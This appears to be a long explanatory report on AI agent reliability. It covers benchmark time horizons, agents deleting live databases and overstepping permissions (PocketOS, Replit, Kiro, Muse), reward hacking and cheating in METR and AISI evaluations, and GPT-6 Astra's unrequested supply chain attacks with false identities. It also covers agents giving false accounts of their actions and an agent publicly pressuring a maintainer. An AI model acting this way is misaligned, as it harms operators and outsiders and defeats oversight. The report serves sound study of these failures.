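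The compounding calculation shows why requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon so much. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of human-equivalent work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's own 80% values differ because it fits its curve to results and does not assume a constant failure rate.

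By May 2026 METR regarded time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, because its test set had too few tasks of that length. An agent's horizon also depends on how METR counts runs in which the agent cheats, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol has three horizons.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update for METR, adds tasks that people would need far longer to finish. These times are estimates (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

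In the same update, the agents did badly at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon measured on software tasks does not carry over to other work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents are no less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. On OSWorld 2.0, only 11% of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour were also easy for agents. Operators therefore cannot assume that a short task is safe to delegate.

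### Work outside benchmarks

Much valuable work, unlike most tests, has no answer that someone can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

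The agents surveyed earlier research, did all the engineering, including repairs to faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, poorly designed experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

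Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared. But the study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Several core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. The engineering result is harder to attribute to bias, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

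Anthropic tested a different kind of open-ended work in *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose stock, set prices and answered customers, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked and directed payments to an account it had invented. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools together largely ended the losses. Requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped. Staff could still talk it into bad ideas, including a contract for onions that would have broken US law. Neither phase yields a failure rate.

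OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on real work by its own researchers. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that over half of the successes on these longer tasks had needed human intervention, though the two reports may not define success in the same way.

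The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Rapid improvement and persistent unreliability

The rise from the earlier score to the latest one is evidence of rapid improvement, but the last column shows the share of work that still falls short.

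| Work | Earlier score | Latest score | Still falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 84.2% |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (reported November 2026) | 54% |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (reported November 2026) | 65% |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks | New test | 20.6% (June 2026) | 79.4% |

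METR's review of Anthropic's internal data adds to the case for rapid improvement. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement.

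Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, raise a similar doubt about tests of paid work, including the Remote Labor Index. The tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean an agent could do a whole job. An employee also has to work out what the client wants and cope when the request changes.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart does. By his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied.

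His comparison is important because it uses work that somebody needed done, but the tasks were not held constant. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. The success rate would understate progress if staff began delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points. OpenAI could separate progress from these changes in delegation by giving each new model the same sample of past research tasks.

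## How do agents on routine work destroy data or stop services?

Agents on routine work tend to destroy data while trying to fix something else. In the best-documented cases, an agent ran into a problem, guessed at a fix and had a credential that let it act on the guess immediately. More of the data could often be recovered than the first headlines suggested, because a copy survived somewhere the agent had not touched.

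### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

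The agent found that two credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the token (a long digital key) it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface that lets other programs control the service. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. It erased the live database along with the volume's backups, which Railway kept in the same place.

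On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Published accounts disagree about the date of the deletion. The OECD files the case under 27 April, but Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Accounts also describe the token differently. Crane says he created it to add and remove custom web domains. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, calls it an account-scoped token, the most powerful kind the company issues. These descriptions are compatible, since Crane is describing the token's purpose and Abdelwahab is describing how much it could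 access.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane had a safer choice. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a token tied to one project and one environment, though he concedes that Railway's set-up page made the broadest token the easiest to create. A token confined to staging would have protected the live database. But the narrower tokens he lists limit only where they work and not which actions they allow, so a token made for domains on the live site might still have been able to delete the live data. The one exception he mentions is a login scheme for outside apps, in which the user grants each permission individually.

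More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It had recovered the data by 27 April, according to an update from Crane that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He says the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that PocketOS got everything back.

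Some later summaries are out of date. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote a month later in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a review for the security company Cyera, that some data was permanently lost. The OECD's AI-generated summary mentions "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, and Mallett (2026) also gives 30 hours in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time since the deletion. When he posted, his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps in their records.

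### Replit, DataTalks.Club, Antigravity and Kiro

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his live database while he had forbidden any changes. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

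DataTalks.Club, a site for data-engineering courses, lost its live database in early 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure by comparing a written plan with a file recording what already exists. That file was missing when he started, so Terraform built duplicates of his existing infrastructure. While removing the duplicates, the agent obtained the old file and used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it, including the live database. The database's automatic snapshots were deleted along with it. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a surviving snapshot and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for leaving such commands to the agent.

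Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, erased a user's drive in late 2025. The user wanted it to clear one project's temporary files, but the deletion command targeted the drive's root directory. He was using a mode that let the agent run commands without his approval.

According to a press report that Halamish and Tokarev summarise, Amazon's agent Kiro chose to delete and recreate part of a live environment while troubleshooting, which disrupted the cost-analysis service of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business, for about 13 hours. In a public reply to the Financial Times in February 2026, Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also said it had since made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

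Amazon's explanation shows how the agent was able to delete the environment, and it fits Wang and colleagues' description of an agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access. The explanation leaves open why the agent chose to delete a working environment, when an engineer with the same access might have looked for a smaller repair.

### A sale under "Allow Always"

An agent with too much permission can also cause trouble without deleting anything. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal assistant Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard, sent the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!",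 although Robb was unavailable and didn't know about the sale. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb first said he had never approved any of this. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that he then went through the records with Meta's staff and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to send messages to buyers. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting any offer.

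According to Mint, Meta found no breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer. Mint reports an accepted offer of $600, but the screenshots show a listing price of CA$15. It also mentions a price display error, which may explain the difference.

Robb had given Muse permission to send messages, and Muse needed no other tool to make a deal. Software can check whether a message is allowed more easily than whether it commits someone to a sale. Abdelwahab is therefore too confident when he writes that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent connected to Railway to go rogue.

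### The lost Swedish season

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a new season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. Several hundred days of work were lost, but the raw footage survived.

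The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed as the story spread. A spokesman first blamed a technical fault, and the channel said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no independently acting AI agent was responsible and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

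TV4 and the newspaper's sources may both be partly right. If an employee gave an agent access to the wrong folder, TV4 could truthfully call the cause human, much as Amazon did with Kiro. An employee could also have deleted the files without any agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has not released the details of its investigation, and nobody has said publicly what the agent's task was. TV4 has an interest in playing down a supplier's use of AI, and the anonymous sources may have seen only part of what happened. Until someone publishes the server's logs, the case is weak evidence about agents, though it is better evidence about backups because Lindqvist herself says that Mastiff's backups failed.

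### From obstacle to damage

The better-documented cases follow a similar sequence. The agent meets an obstacle, guesses how to get past it, has more access than the task needs, and acts without confirmation, and there is no separate backup. Not every case has all of these elements. Muse met no technical obstacle, for instance, and PocketOS turned out to have a separate backup that its founder did not know about. The guess is usually the hardest element to establish, because outsiders have to infer it from what the agent did.

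| Case | What the agent was dealing with | What it could reach | Where an operator or supplier could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Mismatched credentials in staging | The whole Railway account | Access: a token limited to staging. Confirmation: a delay before deletion |
| Replit | Work on an application during a freeze | The live database | Access: a separate test database |
| DataTalks.Club | Duplicate infrastructure | The live site, its database and snapshots | Confirmation: a person reading the list before anything on it is destroyed |
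| Antigravity | One project's temporary files | The whole drive | Access: a sandbox limited to the project's folder |
| Kiro | Troubleshooting in a live environment | An engineer's elevated permissions | Access or confirmation: ordinary permissions, or a second person's approval |
| Muse | A buyer's offer | Any message to a buyer | Confirmation: a question to the seller before accepting |

Narrowing an agent's access is the strongest remedy where it is practical, because it works even if nobody notices the agent's mistake. But some agents need permission to delete data, and their deletions have to be checked beforehand because they usually happen too fast for anyone to intervene later. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions an earlier case in which a developer lost nearly 50,000 files to Claude Code in 103 seconds.

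A confirmation is useful only if the agent can't supply it. An agent that can type a deletion command can also type "DELETE" in a box, so Crane asks for approval through a separate channel, such as a text message. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. After the PocketOS case, Railway applied the same delay to the API and to backups. Unlike an on-screen confirmation, the delay lets the operator reverse a deletion that somebody approved without reading the prompt.

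A separate backup does not prevent an agent's mistake, but it often determines whether the mistake sets a company back a day or puts it out of business. A backup is separate only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. The PocketOS backups that shared a volume with the data were not separate in this sense, and neither were the automatic snapshots at DataTalks.Club.

### Why a written ban is not a barrier

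PocketOS had rules against this behaviour. Cursor's standing instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive or irreversible commands in git, a system that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Crane had also added safety rules for his own project. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, but the written rule did not protect the database in either case.

A rule in a prompt makes the model less likely, often much less likely, to make a forbidden request. If the model makes one anyway, the harness will still pass it on if its settings allow it, and the host will still accept the token. Suppose a written ban cuts the chance of a destructive request from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 100,000. Operators should still expect about ten such requests across a million tasks, all of which the host will refuse if the token does not have permission to delete anything.

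The model also has to interpret the rule. Cursor's instruction named git commands, but the request that deleted the volume was not a git command. Most people would see that the same caution applied, but a rule that relies on the model seeing this is weaker than a control that blocks the action. Even an explicit order can fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the feature meant to enforce such limits.

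Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the services that carry out an agent's requests should enforce the rules. He is not neutral, because this view places much of the blame on his suppliers and he had already contacted lawyers. His own company had left a powerful key in a file the agent could read. But he is right on the technical point, and Railway's changes to its API amount to partial agreement.

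### What an agent's confession can prove

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. News reports called this reply a confession, and Crane describes it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

An agent's own explanation of why it deleted data is weak evidence of the cause. The model writes the explanation from the session record, which already contains the rules, the deletion and the user's complaint. It could produce a fluent list of broken rules whether or not those rules influenced the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

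Crane confirms the part of the answer that says nobody asked for a deletion, and Railway confirms the request and the token. Only the agent's later text supports the claim that it guessed the volume was limited to staging. An investigator could look for the same assumption in what the model wrote before the deletion. That text can also mislead, but the model did not write it to explain the deletion afterward.

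Other agents have given wrong or incomplete accounts of themselves. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) reports that Muse wrote "I never asked for consent" after the keyboard sale. That may be true of the sale itself, but it leaves out the standing permission that Robb later found, which matters more for preventing a repeat.

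In a second, clearer case from September 2026, Muse sent the journalist Jason Aten an article idea that drew on his private messages. Asked how it knew about them, Muse said it had read the notifications on his screen. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that David Singleton of Meta later acknowledged this explanation was false. Meta still says Muse cannot read messages unless the user turns on two settings, and Aten says he never gave it access.

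In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) tested part of Meta's defence. He added code to his own Mac application to see whether it could open the message database without the user's permission, and the operating system blocked it. A second attempt, through another program, triggered a warning that Aten would probably have noticed. These results make a secret bypass less likely, but neither they nor Muse's invented answer can show which settings were active on Aten's computer that day.

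### Cyera's 7,246 reports

Cyera's review provides a larger set of cases for testing the chain. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and forums where engineers discuss failures. They sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system directly caused harm with no outside attacker involved.

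*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is one of a series of posts by Cyera promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

Halamish and Tokarev divide their cases into 59 of poor access control, 22 of exposed data or secrets, and 137 of real-world damage. The total, 218, matches neither the 188 nor the 344, and they don't explain the difference. Some examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another, the retailer Sears left a chatbot's records in a database that anyone could open, which is a serious leak but not an action by an agent.

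The 137 damage cases are still useful for seeing where the chain fits:

| Kind of damage | Cases | Fit with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destroyed code | 65 | Good: Cyera says coding agents without a confirmation step caused most of these |
| Services or physical systems stopped | 30 | Mixed: includes cloud outages like Kiro's, but also stalled robotaxis |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 | Poor: there may be no single dangerous action to confirm |
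| Financial loss | 19 | Mixed: some agents exceeded their access, others simply kept running |

The chain doesn't account for some of the financial cases. One agent made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend, and another spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying the same work. Each call was probably harmless and permitted, so a narrower credential or a confirmation step might not have caught the problem, but a spending limit would have. In another case, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly his whole available balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, into a different account. That case looks more like PocketOS, in that the agent had a broad credential and did not ask before the transfer.

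Hidden errors need different safeguards again. Backups are little help when records have been wrong for a month without anyone noticing, because the backups will contain the same errors.

Cyera did not count how many of its cases began with an obstacle, involved a borrowed credential or lacked a separate backup. Its review therefore supports the chain as a description of deletions, which make up 65 of the 137 damage cases (47%), but cannot show which of these factors is most common. Finding out would require checking each case for every factor, and many of the public accounts have too little detail for that.

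## Why do agents take routes nobody intended?

Agents take unintended routes largely because developers train them to produce results that a computer can score, and a shortcut often scores as well as honest work. They are also more likely to take such routes when limits are unclear or the intended route is blocked. During a test, an agent may also act as though nothing it touches is real. These causes need different remedies. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, for example, but may do little to change a habit learned in training.

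### How training strengthens a shortcut

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. For programming work, the score can come from automated tests like those for the booking website. The developer wants a working site, but the tests measure only whether certain checks pass.

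Suppose a model in training passes the tests in 30% of attempts when it tries to repair the site honestly, and in 95% when it rewrites the tests' expected answers. At first it takes this shortcut in 2% of attempts. After each round, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to use the two routes in the same proportions as in those attempts. In the first round, successful honest repairs make up 29.4% of all attempts (98% × 30%) and successful shortcuts 1.9% (2% × 95%). The shortcut therefore accounts for about 6% of the passes, and the model uses it in that share of the next round's attempts. After five rounds, it uses the shortcut in 87% of attempts. The pass rate has risen from 31% to 86%, while the share of attempts that repair the site has fallen from 29% to 4%.

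Training strengthens whatever the model did before it received a high score, so the model can learn a shortcut without wanting the score or representing the shortcut as cheating. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see this as rapid progress.

The developer could add a check that gives rewritten tests no credit. In this example, the check would have to catch more than 68% of them to stop the shortcut from becoming more common, because its pass rate would then fall below the 30% success rate of honest repairs. If honest repairs succeeded in only 3% of attempts, the check would have to catch about 97%. Shortcuts therefore have the biggest advantage on hard tasks. This fits METR's review of agents inside four AI companies, which found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the work or appear to finish it.

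The problem is older than agents that write code. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so OpenAI expected a high score to reflect good racing. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and didn't finish the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

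The CoastRunners program played only one game. A language model learns from many tasks, and what it learns from one can affect how it handles another. It may therefore carry a habit of satisfying the checker into work that nobody scores for training, such as repairing a real booking website.

### Misread instructions and blocked paths

Some unintended routes come from a simple misunderstanding. Atherton lists an agent called DisMech that reportedly completed a GitHub task meant as a learning exercise for a new contributor. Finishing it would have looked helpful to an agent that saw only an open task. A clear label on the task might have prevented this.

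In other cases an agent finds the permitted route blocked and tries another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model then ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

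Operators often want agents to persist. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were useful partly because they repaired faulty computing environments without help. An agent should usually look for another way when a file is missing and stop when a system refuses it permission, but a score based only on completion rewards it for carrying on in both cases. Training can therefore produce harmful persistence as well as reward hacking. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, one that persists past a limit may do exactly the job its operator wanted.

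| Cause | What might happen at the booking website | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent rewrites the expected answers so that the tests pass | A better measure in training, and tests the agent can't edit |
| Misunderstanding | The agent rewrites the answers because it thinks they are out of date | Clearer instructions |
| Persistence past a limit | The agent repairs the site with a credential it found elsewhere | Narrower access, and training that gives credit for stopping to ask |

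The first two rows describe the same edit. An investigator who saw only the changed file couldn't tell them apart, and would need the record of what the agent had read and written before the change.

### Five models that tried to cheat

AISI has looked for such evidence in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. AISI used another AI model to review the full record of each run, and treats the results as a minimum because the reviewing model can miss cases.

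All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a study by Britain's AISI tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, and AISI infers that the details of a model's training have a large effect.

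In some runs, a model wrote in its reasoning that an action might be cheating and then took it anyway, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for those runs. But often the models wrote nothing about cheating beforehand. When AISI asked them afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time, and some answers may reflect real confusion about the rules. These results are another reason to distrust an agent's later account of its own conduct, such as the PocketOS "confession".

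### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, depended almost entirely on how runs with cheating were scored.

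| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An agent's measured success rate depends on how testers score cheating. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if testers count the cheats as failures, 57% if they discard them and 70% if they count them as successes. GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied much more between these methods because discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

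Each of the three methods can bias the estimate of the model's ability. Scoring a cheat as a failure understates that ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the run assumes that the remaining runs are typical, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

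METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found it partly reassuring that the models cheated openly, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious misconduct. A sharp fall in detected cheating would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that training had stopped models from cheating or that they had become better at hiding it.

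### METR's 44 cases

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents covers a wider range of conduct than cheating on tests. The cases come from three sources:

- METR took 18 from its own tests of AI models.
- It found 24 in public documents, and believes that most of these happened during real use. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three.
- Companies shared two with METR anonymously.

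The sample is not random. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, an AI agent searched for documents, and METR included every incident described in enough detail. There may therefore be many Anthropic cases only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct.

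METR rates each case separately for overreach and deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resisting an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt.

Claude Opus 4.7 then scored each case within its tier. For overreach, it considered how hard the same thing would have been for a person, and for deception, how hard the conduct would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the 44 cases involve Opus 4.7 itself, so small differences between scores should carry little weight.

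In 25 of the cases (57%), the agent both overreached and deceived. An agent does both when it takes a forbidden shortcut and then presents the result as honest work. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

METR also says that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if somebody had applied it, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, so the sample is biased towards conduct that leaves traces. Monitoring can also catch an agent too late to stop it, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS shows.

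### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network

On 28 September 2026 AISI published an experiment on whether newer OpenAI models would attack targets outside the scope of a security test. The experiment followed an incident in AISI's own testing, in which AISI says agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The experiment was a simulation and touched no live systems.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install or build into their own products. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra used false identities to deceive simulated software developers.

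AISI had made such conduct easier to observe. It switched off the classifiers, the separate programs that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI also gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model began with evidence that the obvious routes were closed. The 29.2% is therefore a failure rate for this scenario without the usual safeguards, and it does not predict how often the public version of Astra would attack anyone.

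Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator who sets up automatic replies to keep an agent working could create the same problem by accident.

AISI then narrowed the written scope of the test to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified its actions by claiming that they were not dangerous or not forbidden.

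OpenAI's own tests appear to show the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

Both sets of results can be correct because they come from different tests. A model might learn to respect a named target and still attack someone else's software when a hard task seems to require it. OpenAI added a related caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. For an operator, finding no failures in one test is good evidence about similar tasks but weak evidence about other tasks.

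### Two cases outside formal tests

An agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. After the project closed its pull request (a proposal to change the code), the agent allegedly published a personal, accusatory blog post about one of the volunteer maintainers in February 2026. Atherton classes this as a failure of agent software, not as misuse by a person.

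Persistence describes this case better than reward hacking in the narrow sense, which fits badly because a blog post does not make code pass a test. If the agent's goal was to get its code accepted, the maintainer's refusal was the obstacle, and public criticism was a way to put pressure on him. The classification also depends on what the operator had asked for. The post would be a crude way of following instructions if the operator had told the agent to argue its case in public, but if the operator had asked only for code, the agent chose a new kind of action that affected a person outside the task.

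In the second case, one of OpenAI's long-horizon models, which are built to work on a single task for a long time, posted to public GitHub against its instructions, so an unstated limit can't explain the action. The model may have lost track of the rule during a long task, as agents in the OSWorld 2.0 tests lost details they had gathered earlier. Or it may have given more weight to finishing the job than to following the rule. These explanations call for different fixes, because repeating the rule at every step would help a model that had lost track of it but might not help one that put finishing the job first.

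### Habit, ambiguity or belief in a test?

The best general explanation is that agents learn the habit in training. This explains why every model in AISI's study cheated, and why some models identified an action as possible cheating and went ahead anyway. It also fits what the agents seem to be trying to do. METR knows of many cases in which agents broke rules to finish a task or appear to finish it, but of none outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence is indirect, though, because outsiders rarely see how a company rewarded its model. A company could test the explanation directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with much stricter checks for shortcuts, and comparing how they behave on new work.

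Ambiguous limits seem to affect how often agents take unintended routes. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change the rate of cheating. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* compares the effects of varying features of a model's situation, partly in response to critics who say that earlier studies found bad conduct by deliberately looking for it. The goal in the prompt, conflicts between goals, and instructions about whether to act independently had some of the largest effects. Telling a model not to do things that people would disapprove of also had a large effect.

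Operators can therefore make unintended routes less common by writing better instructions, but instructions don't always prevent them. Astra carried out attacks under the narrower instructions, and written bans failed at PocketOS and Replit.

The third explanation is that an agent breaks rules because it believes it is in a test where nobody can get hurt. This is plausible for the 2026 break-ins in which, according to Anthropic, Claude's instructions wrongly described the environment as an offline simulation. A model that trusted those instructions would have had reason to treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise.

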